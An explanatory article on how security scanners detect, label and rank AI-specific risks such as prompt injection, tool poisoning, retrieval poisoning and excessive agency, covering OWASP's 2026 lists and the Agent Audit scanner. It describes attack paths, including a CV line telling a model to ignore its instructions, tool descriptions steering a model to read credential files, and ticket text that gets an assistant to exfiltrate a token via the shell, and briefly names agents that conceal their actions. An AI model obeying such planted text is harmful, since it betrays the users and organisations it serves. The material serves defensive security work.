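# How security scanners classify, explain and rank AI-specific vulnerabilities

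## What a scanner reports and the four AI-specific risks

A security scanner is a program that examines other software and lists the security problems it finds. Developers run scanners on their own machines or in the automated pipeline that builds and tests each code change. Each listed problem is called a finding and has a location (such as a line in a file or a setting), a category and usually a severity. For most of their history, scanners have looked for faults in ordinary code, such as a web form that lets a user's input change a database query. Newer scanners also report weaknesses that exist only because a language model reads text and acts on it.

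*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a newer kind of scanner, an open-source program for AI applications written mainly in Python. Each finding includes a file location or configuration path and advice on how to fix the problem. Developers can read the findings in a terminal or export them as SARIF, a standard format that code editors and GitHub's code-scanning page can open. Each finding also has a confidence score, which places it in one of four tiers, from "block" at 0.92 and above down to "suppressed" below 0.30. Confidence is easy to confuse with severity, since a red label beside a finding could mean either. Confidence is how likely the finding is to be real, while severity is how much damage a real problem could do. Teams that use Agent Audit set a separate severity threshold at which the build fails.

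### How an agent works in one pass

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A tool is a function the model can call, and the tool's developer describes it to the model in plain language. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol for connecting agents to servers that offer tools and data. The application that runs the agent and connects it to these servers is called the host. The code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Desktop are both hosts.

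*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes how a host handles a user's request. The host sends the model a message containing the system prompt (standing instructions from the host's developer), the available tools with their descriptions, and the context, which holds the user's request and the earlier conversation. The model replies with the name of a tool and values for its parameters. The host calls that tool on the server and sends the result back to the model, which writes an answer or names another tool. When an agent searches a collection of documents, the passages it retrieves also become part of the text sent to the model.

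*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, gives the example of a weather tool. The server provides the tool's name, an input schema and the description "Get current weather information for a location". The model supplies "New York", and the server returns a line of text with the temperature and cloud cover. The model would read whatever the server's owner wrote in the description or the result.

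This matters for security because the model's output triggers an action. MCP's maintainers describe tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own. They advise that a person should always be able to refuse a call, but the protocol does not require hosts to ask for approval. The hosts that Li and Gao studied ask by default but also offer an auto-run mode that skips this step. These hosts did not independently check the model's choice of tool, and they went ahead even when the tool no longer existed on any server and appeared only in the conversation history.

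### Why ordinary injection defences do not carry over

SQL injection is an older, similar problem. An attacker types a fragment of database language into a web form, the application pastes it into a query, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's values separately so that the database engine can never treat a value as a command. Scanners rely heavily on fixes of this kind. In taint analysis, a scanner traces data through code from an untrusted source to a dangerous operation, called the sink, and it can downgrade or drop the finding if the data passes through a known safe function on the way.

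David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the analogy between the two is dangerous. He wrote it for security professionals who, in his experience, often assume the problems are alike. A database handles instructions and data separately, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The model may well comply, because nothing inside it separates the recruiter's instructions from the candidate's.

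Developers can mark the untrusted part of a prompt, train a model to give priority to the developer's instructions, or run a detector over incoming text. David C grants that some of these measures make an attack harder, but he sees little value in filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He argues from how models work, without measurements, that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. In a post on tool labels, MCP's maintainers likewise write that current models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones that an attacker has put in a web page, an email or a calendar event (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

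David C instead proposes treating the model as a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them, and limiting what it can do. He approvingly quotes a rule of thumb that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, takes a similar position. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises developers in its 2026 list to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to constrain what the model may do.

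A scanner can close an SQL injection finding when the developer adds a parameterised query, but a filter or a stern sentence in the system prompt is not a comparable reason to close a prompt injection finding. The scanner can reasonably give credit for controls outside the model, such as a short list of permitted commands or an approval step. Ordinary defences also still work downstream of the model. A parameterised query protects the database as well as before when the model supplies only a value, such as a customer's name, but it offers no protection when the model writes the whole command.

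### The four risks

Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. The CV is an indirect case because the attacker never accesses the recruiter's system and only writes text that the system will later process. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP defines prompt injection more broadly, as any input, even from a legitimate user, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

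Tool poisoning means placing hidden or misleading instructions in a tool's description or other metadata. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) points out that names, descriptions and input schemas enter the model's context before the model calls any tool. A poisoned tool can therefore harm a user who never uses it. The attack can also work when the server's code is harmless. Li and Gao give the example of a description that steers the model into reading credential files with another tool.

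In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants text in a document store so that a model retrieves it and is misled. If the text contains an instruction, the attack is a form of prompt injection. The text may instead contain a falsehood, such as a wrong address for an internal package server, which leaves no instruction for a detector to find. OWASP's list for agents groups poisoned retrieval stores with poisoned memory, and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises the aim as planting false knowledge, biasing the agent's logic or triggering hidden behaviour. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), text in a document store affects every later session that reads from it, whereas a malicious chat message normally affects only one conversation.

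Excessive agency means giving an application more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* has an example of each. An agent that should only read documents gets an extension that can also delete them. A tool meant to read a database logs in with an account that can change and erase records. An application deletes a user's files without asking. OWASP counts a model's own mistakes among the triggers, so harm can occur without an attacker. Excessive agency determines how much harm follows once something else has misled the model.

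### A coding assistant with five findings

Suppose a company gives its developers a coding assistant that proposes code changes, which a developer reviews and the company's build pipeline tests. The assistant reads issue tickets, searches an internal index of documentation, connects to an MCP server run by a third party and can run shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer directly. It fetches code using a token, a secret string that works as a password. The token is a non-human identity, meaning an account, key or token used by software rather than a person. A round of scanning produces five findings.

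| Finding | Location | Problem | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Code that passes the model's output to the shell | Ticket text reaches a shell command through the model | Prompt injection |
| B | A tool on the third-party MCP server | The tool's description hides an instruction | Tool poisoning |
| C | Permissions of the documentation index | Any employee can write to the index | Retrieval poisoning |
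| D | The assistant's list of tools | The task does not need the shell tool | Excessive agency |
| E | The repository token | The token never expires and covers every repository | Credential |

E would be a problem even in software without a model. The example includes it because the other findings lead to it. Anyone who can file a ticket can write that reproducing the bug requires running a certain command first. If the model follows that instruction, the shell runs the command, which could read the token and send it to an outside address. The attacker then has access to every repository until the company notices.

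The MCP team describe a demonstration built the same way, in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. In their words, an agent with unrestrained shell access "sits one injected instruction away from exfiltration". They conclude that risk depends on all the tools in a session, because users mix tools from several servers. Whether a tool that searches email is safe, for example, depends on what else the agent can do. A scanner that examines one tool at a time will miss risks that come from combining tools.

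### Weakness, vulnerability, risk and incident

A weakness is a type of mistake that can leave software open to attack. MITRE catalogues weaknesses in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists command injection as CWE-78 and the confused deputy as CWE-441. A vulnerability is an exploitable flaw in a particular product, and a CVE is a public identifier for one known vulnerability. CVE-2023-29374 concerns LangChain, a popular library for building agents. A LangChain component meant for arithmetic executed code written by the model, so an attacker could run a program by asking a crafted question. Zhang and colleagues include a reproduction of this vulnerability in their tests.

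Risk combines the likelihood and consequences of harm in a given setting. An OWASP list records kinds of risk, not individual flaws, though OWASP (2026) maps the entries of its current list for language model applications to CWE and other catalogues. An incident is an event in which harm or a breach has occurred. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) distinguishes vulnerabilities from incidents when it notes that MCP deployments have already produced both critical CVEs and incidents such as data leaks.

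Usage is looser than this. OWASP calls excessive agency a "vulnerability" in a list of risks. Invicti reports that OWASP checked its 2026 list against 7,714 "incidents" from public vulnerability databases, though a record in such a database may describe a flaw that nobody exploited. Li and Gao are stricter than most. They call a host's failure to check the model's choices a design limitation and a malicious tool description an attack vector, and they reserve "vulnerability" for concrete, exploitable flaws. Their scanner flagged 833 servers from four public registries for vulnerabilities in that sense and 18 for suspicious or vulnerable descriptions.

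In strict usage, A is a vulnerability in the company's assistant, of a type that CWE covers. It will not get a CVE, because the CVE programme deals with products that outsiders can obtain and the assistant is in-house. C, D and E are weaknesses in the company's setup and may cause no harm for years. B differs because somebody has already written the hidden instruction. If the assistant has obeyed it, B is also an incident, and the company will have to check its logs to see whether that happened.

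### Static, metadata and dynamic scanning

Static scanning reads code and configuration without running them. It suits A because the scanner can mark ticket text as an untrusted source and the shell call as a sink, then look for a path between them. The code shows that text goes into the model and a command comes out, but whether a particular sentence in a ticket would change the command depends on the model, which the scanner does not query. A static finding of this type therefore establishes only that a path exists. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation of Agent Audit, which does not execute or simulate injection attacks.

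Metadata scanning is the natural way to find B. The scanner connects to an MCP server, requests its list of tools and examines their names, descriptions and schemas without calling any tool. Agent Audit has a separate command for this. Li and Gao observe that conventional static analysis ignores tool descriptions because they are prose. A clean result can quickly go out of date, because MCP allows a server's list of tools to change. The labels that a server attaches to its own tools can't replace a scan. MCP defines four optional hints, one of which declares a tool read-only, and its maintainers warn that a dishonest server can set that hint and still delete files.

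Dynamic scanning runs the system. The tester feeds an agent hostile tickets or documents and watches what it does, or sends crafted inputs to a tool. Zhang and colleagues cite the example of Garak, an Nvidia program that probes language models with attacks. Dynamic scanning is the only one of the three methods that can show a model obeying a planted instruction, but its results can vary because a model may answer the same input differently each time. Li and Gao ran each experiment five times for every pairing of host and model, yet they claim only that the attacks are feasible and don't estimate how often they succeed. A clean dynamic scan means that those attacks failed on that model, so the company would have to repeat the scan after switching to another.

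For C and E, a scanner mostly has to check permissions: who can write to the index, what the token gives access to, and when it expires. D is harder to assess. A scanner can easily list the assistant's tools, but it can't tell whether one is unnecessary without knowing what the assistant is for, and the project's files often don't include that information.

### Severity and priority

Severity is how much harm exploiting a vulnerability would cause. Priority is how soon to fix it, which depends on severity, how likely an attack is, what the affected system is worth and how much work the repair takes. Three established systems cover different parts of this assessment. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates technical severity from 0 to 10; the LangChain flaw got 9.8. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published CVE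 in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that uses facts about a vulnerability, such as whether attackers are already exploiting it, to select an action such as "act now".

All three were developed for conventional software, and they fit the coding assistant unevenly. EPSS can't score any of the five findings, because none of them has a CVE. CVSS can rate A fairly easily, since command injection is a familiar vulnerability, but D is an unnecessary tool that works exactly as its developer intended, so it is hard to say what the score would measure. OWASP's draft score, AIVSS, raises a CVSS score according to what the agent can do. Links between findings also complicate scoring. E looks moderate on its own because an attacker must first get the token, but A is a way to get it.

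## The OWASP lists for language model applications and agents

A scanner has to name a problem before it can rate it. The names for AI-specific findings often come from one of two lists that OWASP's GenAI Security Project publishes, one for applications built on language models and one for agents. Volunteers wrote both lists to help organisations decide which kinds of risk deserve attention. The entries are less suited to labelling a single flaw in a single place, which is how scanners use them.

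### Ten risks for applications

OWASP began the list for applications in 2023. The list's founder, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs that the risks on it were purely theoretical at the time and that prompt injection still seemed comparable to SQL injection. A second edition, labelled 2025, came out in November 2024, and a third in early August 2026. This table follows the order in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* and in Invicti's summary. ReversingLabs mistakenly swaps the sixth and seventh entries.

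| 2026 label | Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | LLM01 |
| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | The application reveals confidential or personal data | LLM02 |
| LLM03 | Excessive Agency | The model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs | LLM06 |
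| LLM04 | Supply Chain | A model, dataset, tool or library from outside brings a flaw or an attack with it | LLM03 |
| LLM05 | Data and Model Poisoning | An attacker tampers with training data or stored documents | LLM04 |
| LLM06 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or takes the service down | LLM10 |
| LLM07 | Misinformation | A wrong but credible output misleads a person or another program | LLM09 |
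| LLM08 | Hidden Context Exposure | Outsiders extract the system prompt, tool schemas or other hidden text | LLM07 (as System Prompt Leakage) |
| LLM09 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the search index leak or corrupt data | LLM08 |
| LLM10 | Improper Output Handling | The application uses the model's output without checking it | LLM05 |

(An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage. Document search in these applications typically works by comparing embeddings.)

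Several entries broadened in 2026 but kept their names. Prompt Injection now includes instructions hidden in images and audio, as Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports. Improper Output Handling now covers terminals and code editors that act on control characters in a model's output, as well as programs that automatically fetch links the model writes, which an attacker can use to send data out. A scanner written for the 2025 entry may have no rule for either case.

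The ten entries also differ in kind. According to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), OWASP arranges them in three concentric rings. The outer ring contains the entry points: prompt injection, the supply chain, and poisoned data or models. The middle ring contains conditions that help an attack progress: hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses, improper output handling and excessive agency. The centre contains the resulting harms: disclosure of sensitive information, runaway consumption and misinformation. One attack can therefore involve three or four entries, which explains much of the overlap between labels.

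### Ten risks for agents

OWASP published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario explain that the project's leaders had already covered excessive agency in the older list but felt that agents needed fuller treatment. The post gives an example for six of the ten entries.

| Label | Risk | What goes wrong | Example named at launch |
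|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden prompts make an assistant leak data | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse | An agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let an agent act far beyond its intended scope | None |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons components that the agent loads while running | GitHub MCP exploit |
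| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Instructions in plain language end in code running on a machine | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted text changes behaviour long after the first interaction | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect groups of agents | None |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads and grows through automated pipelines | None |
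| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful | None |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent conceals what it does or acts on its own account | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that "these are not theoretical risks", but four of the entries have no example to support that claim. Hundreds of people contributed to the list, and a board with members from NIST (the US standards institute), Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the Alan Turing Institute reviewed it. The launch post mentions no vote or incident count that would explain why goal hijack is ASI01 and rogue agents are ASI10, so there is little reason to read much into the order.

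OWASP explicitly distinguished the two lists in the 2026 edition. The list for applications treats the model as a component inside a program. The project leaders, quoted by Help Net Security, say the risk moves to the agentic list "the moment that model becomes an actor", with tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions and downstream effects. A program that summarises a customer's email for a clerk uses the model as a component, while the company's coding assistant is an actor because it reads tickets and runs shell commands.

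The division between the two lists works for systems but much less well for findings. Excessive Agency is on the list for components, although a model needs tools to have this problem, and it moved up in 2026 because of agents. OWASP therefore added cross-references from Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption to the agentic list. Invicti reports that OWASP considers neither list complete on its own and that teams with agents need both. A scanner can therefore properly give a finding in the coding assistant labels from both lists.

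### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

Earlier editions were based on practitioners' judgement alone. For 2026 the project also gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category. Of the records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to be classified. The practitioners' vote counted for about three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for about one-quarter.

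The project leaders gave the data a low weight so that "one noisy year of data" would not overturn the judgement of people who work on these systems every day, Help Net Security reports. They considered a weight of one quarter enough to move an entry by a tier when the two sources differed widely.

The practitioners' vote and the incident data were close on some entries. Both supported keeping Sensitive Information Disclosure second. Excessive Agency climbed three places, and Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in a release by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), calls it the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record match most clearly. The vote and the data differed widely on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. Misinformation had the widest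 gap on the list, near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident data, and it rose from ninth to seventh.

A weighted average of each entry's positions in the vote and the data could explain where OWASP placed misinformation, but not why it placed prompt injection above Sensitive Information Disclosure. If misinformation was ninth in the vote and second in the data (illustrative figures, since the accounts give only "near the bottom" and "near the top"), it would score 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25, which fits its actual place. Prompt injection was first in the vote and eleventh at best in the data, so it would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive Information Disclosure was second in both, so it would score 2 and rank above prompt injection.

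Prompt injection nonetheless kept first place. OWASP may have combined finer measures than positions, such as each entry's share of the vote, so that a large lead among practitioners could outweigh a low rank in the data. Or the project leaders may have used their discretion. ReversingLabs, drawing on the project leaders, reports that the weighting determines every final position. Invicti instead says the entry stayed first mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the low count. If Invicti is right, its first place depends heavily on whether that explanation is sound.

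Some practitioners also object to what the list treats as a risk. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, argues that a system can find and repair its own security gaps only if it has enough freedom to act, so cutting an agent's powers may leave it less secure. This is a fair warning against removing tools indiscriminately, but OWASP's entry concerns powers beyond what the task needs, and a system whose task is to repair itself needs more powers. The company's assistant can do its work without the shell tool in finding D, so the entry applies to that tool.

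### Testing the "defense effect"

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect": teams work hard to prevent the attack, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk. This could well be true. Similarly, a low rate of influenza among vaccinated hospital staff doesn't show that the vaccine was unnecessary.

A low count could mean either that defenders blocked the attacks or that nobody recorded them. To tell which, OWASP would need figures on attempted attacks as well as successful ones, or a comparison between well-defended applications and neglected ones. The press accounts of the 2026 edition mention neither. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive data, yet those leaks still appear in the record. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning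 to detect them. If he is right, defenses can explain the low count only if the successful ones are mostly outside the model, in permissions and approval steps.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) studied security advisories on GitHub, which are public notices that warn users of a flaw in an open-source package. The researchers found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 that mentioned language models or related software. They excluded advisories for packages with little connection to language models, then drew a random sample of 100 from the rest. Two of the researchers labelled each sampled advisory by hand using the 2025 edition of OWASP's list, with more than one label where needed.

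Prompt injection appeared in 18 of the 100 sampled, behind only supply chain (44) and excessive agency (20), and misinformation appeared in none. OWASP found nearly the reverse in its own corpus, where misinformation ranked near the top and prompt injection missed the top ten. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of several percentage points either way, which is far too small to explain the difference.

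Much of this difference probably comes from what people report to each kind of database. A maintainer files an advisory when a package has a flaw that users can fix by updating. If a chatbot invents a refund policy, there is no package to update, so nobody files an advisory. Such an event would go into a database of AI harms, and OWASP included one of these. How much this raised misinformation's rank depends on how many of the 6,639 records came from that database. GitHub's advisories have the opposite bias, since nearly all of them concern components that other software depends on, which helps explain the 44 supply chain labels. Shifat and colleagues caution that the absence of misinformation may reflect reporting habits rather than an absence of the risk.

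Under-reporting would also affect prompt injection more than most risks. An in-house flaw such as finding A does not enter a public vulnerability database. When a flaw does become public, the record may not mention a model. GitHub's advisories have fields for the package, the severity and the CWE type, but none for whether a language model was involved. One advisory for spacy-llm, a library that connects language models to text-processing software, is labeled CWE-94, code injection. The label is correct, but it doesn't show that the attack went through prompt templates and model-generated text, so anyone counting by CWE would not recognize it as a case involving a language model.

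Classifier error is harder to assess. OWASP could not sort 1,075 records, and these would distort the result if prompt injection were unusually common among them. That is possible, because brief records often describe the damage but not how the attacker got in. Some injections may also be missing from the count because they were sorted into other categories. In the GitHub sample, at least 13 of the 18 advisories labeled as prompt injection were also labeled as improper output handling or excessive agency. If OWASP's classifiers gave each record only one category, they could have counted many injections as something else. The two researchers also disagreed on some labels. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is substantial agreement, but they still differed on a fair number of cases.

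The choice of database is the best-supported explanation for the low count of prompt injection, because prompt injection returns to the three most common risks when a different database is used. Defences may still account for part of the shortfall, but the low count can't show that they are working, as Invicti claims it does. Practitioners had good reason to keep prompt injection high on the list, and the low count should not reassure a company whose own scanner has just reported A.

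### One finding, several entries

Findings A (ticket text that reaches the shell) and B (the poisoned tool description) each have several defensible labels under both OWASP lists.

| Finding | List for applications, 2026 | List for agents |
|---|---|---|
| A | LLM01, because ticket text steers the model; LLM10, because the code passes the model's output to the shell unchecked; LLM03, because the assistant has a shell tool it does not need | ASI01, if the ticket replaces the agent's goal; ASI02, if the agent misuses the shell tool; ASI05, because the path ends in code execution |
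| B | LLM01, because the model follows text in a description; LLM04, because the text comes from an outside supplier | ASI04, because the company loads a poisoned component at run time; ASI01, if the instruction takes over the agent's goal |

These labels all fit A because they describe different points on the same path, one that real flaws often follow. Shifat and colleagues found that 37 of their 100 advisories needed more than one label. Seven combined prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency, the same three that fit A. In one of the seven, an attacker's prompt influenced the values that a model supplied to a tool, and the software failed to restrict them before they reached a part of the system that executes commands. Shifat and colleagues also describe a similar route from prompt to tool to command in a separate MCP deployment.

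The label affects what a developer does next. A developer who sees "prompt injection" may work on the input, perhaps by filtering tickets. "Improper output handling" directs attention to the line of code before the shell, where a short list of permitted commands would help regardless of what the ticket says. "Excessive agency" might lead the developer to remove the shell tool, which would eliminate the path. Prompt injection is the most natural of the three labels for A, but it suggests the weakest repair.

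Inconsistent labels can also produce duplicate findings. If one scanner reports A as LLM01 and another as LLM10, a dashboard that groups by label will show two problems. The team may then close one and leave the other open, or count a single repair twice. Matching findings by location works better, since both scanners should point to the same shell call. A scanner could also choose its main label based on where the developer can make the repair and list the others as related. For A, the main label would be LLM10, and LLM01 would be listed as related because it describes how the attacker reaches the shell call.

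OWASP seems to accept multiple labels for the same incident. According to Claw Times, a small news site, OWASP's review of exploits from early 2026 covered eight incidents and assigned each one to both lists. This is sensible in a review that people read from start to finish, but a single category field in a scanner's output loses most of that information.

### Numbers that change their meaning

The numbers on the list for applications are ranks, so they can change whenever OWASP revises the order. Between 2025 and 2026, every number from LLM03 to LLM10 came to refer to a different risk. Version 1.1, the final version of the first edition, had another arrangement.

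| Number | Version 1.1 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM05 | Supply Chain | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
| LLM06 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM08 | Excessive Agency | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
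| LLM10 | Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

A scanner that reports D as "LLM06" is right under the 2025 edition, but a developer who looks up that number in the 2026 edition will read about runaway costs and may well set a spending limit. Research results are just as easy to misread. Shifat and colleagues report LLM03, meaning supply chain problems, in 44% of their sample. A reader using the current list would conclude that nearly half of the advisories involved excessive agency, more than twice the true share.

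Guides keep using old numbers long after OWASP changes them. SecurityElites' *OWASP Top 10 LLM Vulnerabilities 2026* still calls sensitive information disclosure LLM06 and excessive agency LLM08, their numbers in version 1.1. The security company CrowdStrike also explains version 1.1 on its page about the list.

OWASP's own website added to the confusion. A Taiwanese blogger who writes as Eric checked it on 5 and 12 August 2026 and reported what he found in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (2026). Both times, the main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition and stated that there was no newer one, although the 2026 document was already available elsewhere on the site. Scanner developers who consulted the main page that week could have copied eight outdated numbers without realizing it.

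OWASP's full labels include the year, as in "LLM06:2025", and a scanner that always prints the full label avoids most confusion between editions. It should also print the risk's name, since names have changed less than numbers. Names do sometimes change, though. System Prompt Leakage became Hidden Context Exposure and expanded to include tool schemas and retrieved policy text. A company that charts its findings over time will also have to convert old labels when its scanner adopts a new edition. Otherwise, the chart for "LLM06" will switch from excessive agency to unbounded consumption even if the code hasn't changed.

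The agentic list has had only one edition so far, so its entry numbers have not changed. People commonly cite it as the 2026 list, which can mislead readers because OWASP published it in December 2025.

### The mapping to nine frameworks

In the 2025 edition, each entry had its own links to related frameworks. The 2026 edition replaces them with one appendix that maps all ten risks to nine external references. Invicti lists them, and they serve rather different readers:

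- MITRE ATLAS and MITRE ATT&CK catalogue the techniques that attackers use, ATLAS against AI systems and ATT&CK against computer systems generally.
- CWE, also from MITRE, covers the underlying weaknesses in software.
- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its companion for generative AI, AI 600-1, help organisations manage risk, while the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix lists safeguards that an auditor can check.
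- The other three are OWASP's own: the agentic list, a guide to data security for generative AI, and AIVSS, the draft severity score.

The appendix names the exact version of each framework, so a later revision of CWE, for example, does not change what a mapping means. A compliance team can use the appendix to report findings in the terms its auditors expect without working through all ten entries. The OWASP GenAI Security Project has also released a separate open crosswalk that connects its guidance to other security and compliance frameworks.

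However, a mapping between categories cannot classify an individual finding. In the GitHub sample, the 44 supply chain advisories involved 37 different CWE types, from command injection to missing authentication, so knowing that a finding belongs to Supply Chain reveals almost nothing about its CWE type. The CWE type is also a poor guide to the OWASP category. CWE-77, a general category for command injection, appeared with excessive agency eight times, prompt injection five times, supply chain five times and improper output handling four times.

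Shifat and colleagues conclude that developers need both systems, because CWE describes how the code fails and OWASP's list describes how an attacker reaches the failure through a model. Most of the flaws they saw were familiar, such as code injection and unsafe handling of stored data. CWE-1427, MITRE's type for prompt injection, was not among the ten most common. The combination works well on finding A, where CWE-78 indicates that text reaches a shell command and LLM01:2026 adds that the text can come from anyone who files a ticket. A scanner has to establish both facts from the code, since the appendix only suggests CWE types to consider.

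### Why a rank is not a severity

An entry's position reflects how much practitioners worry about a kind of risk across all applications, adjusted for how often it appears in the record. OWASP's ranking doesn't measure the severity of a particular finding, which depends on details of the system that contains the flaw, such as the coding assistant's shell tool and token.

A single entry can cover both trivial and serious cases. OWASP rates Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08:2026) anywhere from informational to critical. Disclosing an assistant's system prompt hardly matters if the prompt only asks for polite answers, but it could lead to a serious breach if the prompt contains a working password.

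A category's rank also depends on the other categories. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth in the same edition that widened its scope. Advait Patel, creator of the OWASP project DockSec, told ReversingLabs that it fell "because everything above it got more urgent, not because output handling got safe". A flaw of this type that was critical in July 2026 was still critical in August. If the company sorted its queue by OWASP number, finding A would come first if its scanner labeled it LLM01 and last if it labeled it LLM10, even though the attacker would get the same shell either way.

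## Finding prompt injection in code: Agent Audit and VIPER-MCP

Before a scanner can label finding A, it has to detect that text from a ticket can reach the shell. Taint analysis is suited to this but has to be adapted, because the path runs through a language model. Two research tools from 2026 adapt it. Agent Audit reads the code and reports such paths, while VIPER-MCP finds a path and then attacks the program to test whether the path is exploitable.

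### Tracing finding A

Reduced to three lines of Python, A could look like this:

```python
ticket = fetch_ticket(ticket_id)
reply = model.invoke("Suggest a command that reproduces this bug: " + ticket)
subprocess.run(reply, shell=True)
```

The first line is the source, so the scanner marks the variable `ticket` as tainted. Taint propagates to any value computed from a tainted value, so the prompt in the second line, which contains the ticket, is tainted too. The scanner reports a path if tainted text can reach the sink in the third line.

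A sanitiser is an operation that makes a value safe for a particular sink before the value reaches it. For example, Python's `shlex.quote` quotes a value so that the shell reads it as one piece of text. This would protect the assistant if the model supplied only a file name. In A, the model writes the whole command, and quoting a whole command stops it from working. A needs a sanitiser that checks the command against a short list of permitted commands.

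A conventional scanner is likely to stop tracking the ticket's text at the second line, because `model.invoke` sends the prompt to a model and returns new text, and no line of the program copies the ticket into `reply`. One solution is a rule that a tainted prompt always produces a tainted reply. Another is to treat every model reply as an untrusted source. The second also covers hostile text that reached the model from outside the code, such as a tool description on somebody else's server. But the reported path may then begin at the model, which leaves the developer to work out who could have written the text.

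Tools cause a second problem. To give an agent a tool, a developer typically writes an ordinary function and attaches a marker such as `@tool`. The rest of the program may never call that function. Instead, the agent framework calls it when the model outputs a tool call, using the parameter values in that output. A scanner without a rule for the marker finds a function with no callers and may not treat its parameters as untrusted. A scanner for agents has to recognise where model output enters the code and treat that output as untrusted.

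In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues wrote that three widely used scanners, Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, did neither. Bandit matches risky patterns in Python code, Semgrep does the same in more than 30 languages, and CodeQL, the engine behind GitHub's code scanning, follows data from function to function.

### How Agent Audit works

Agent Audit runs four scanners in parallel, which check Python code, passwords and keys, MCP configuration files and excessive privileges. A shared rule engine sorts their results by confidence, removes duplicates and assigns each result to one of 57 rules. Each of OWASP's ten agentic categories has at least one rule, and supply chain (ten), tool misuse (nine) and identity and privilege abuse (nine) have the most. But Agent Audit reads code without running it, so it can't find much of what OWASP means by rogue agents.

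The Python scanner treats function parameters, replies from a model and data from web requests as sources. It builds a graph of how values move through the code and searches it for a route from a source to a sink, such as a shell command, a database query or `eval`, which runs text as Python code. It recognises 12 ways of marking a function as a tool. Findings start with a confidence of 0.90 inside a tool and 0.55 in an ordinary function. If the route passes through a known sanitiser, the scanner multiplies the confidence by 0.20.

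If the shell call in A sits inside a tool, the finding starts at 0.90, which puts it in the "warn" tier, just below the 0.92 needed for "block". A sanitiser on the route lowers the figure to 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18, and Agent Audit suppresses the finding. That is reasonable for `shlex.quote` around a file name, but Agent Audit also counts `isinstance`, Python's check of a value's type, as a sanitiser. Unless some other adjustment intervened, checking that the command is a string would suppress the finding for A, even though a malicious command would pass the same check.

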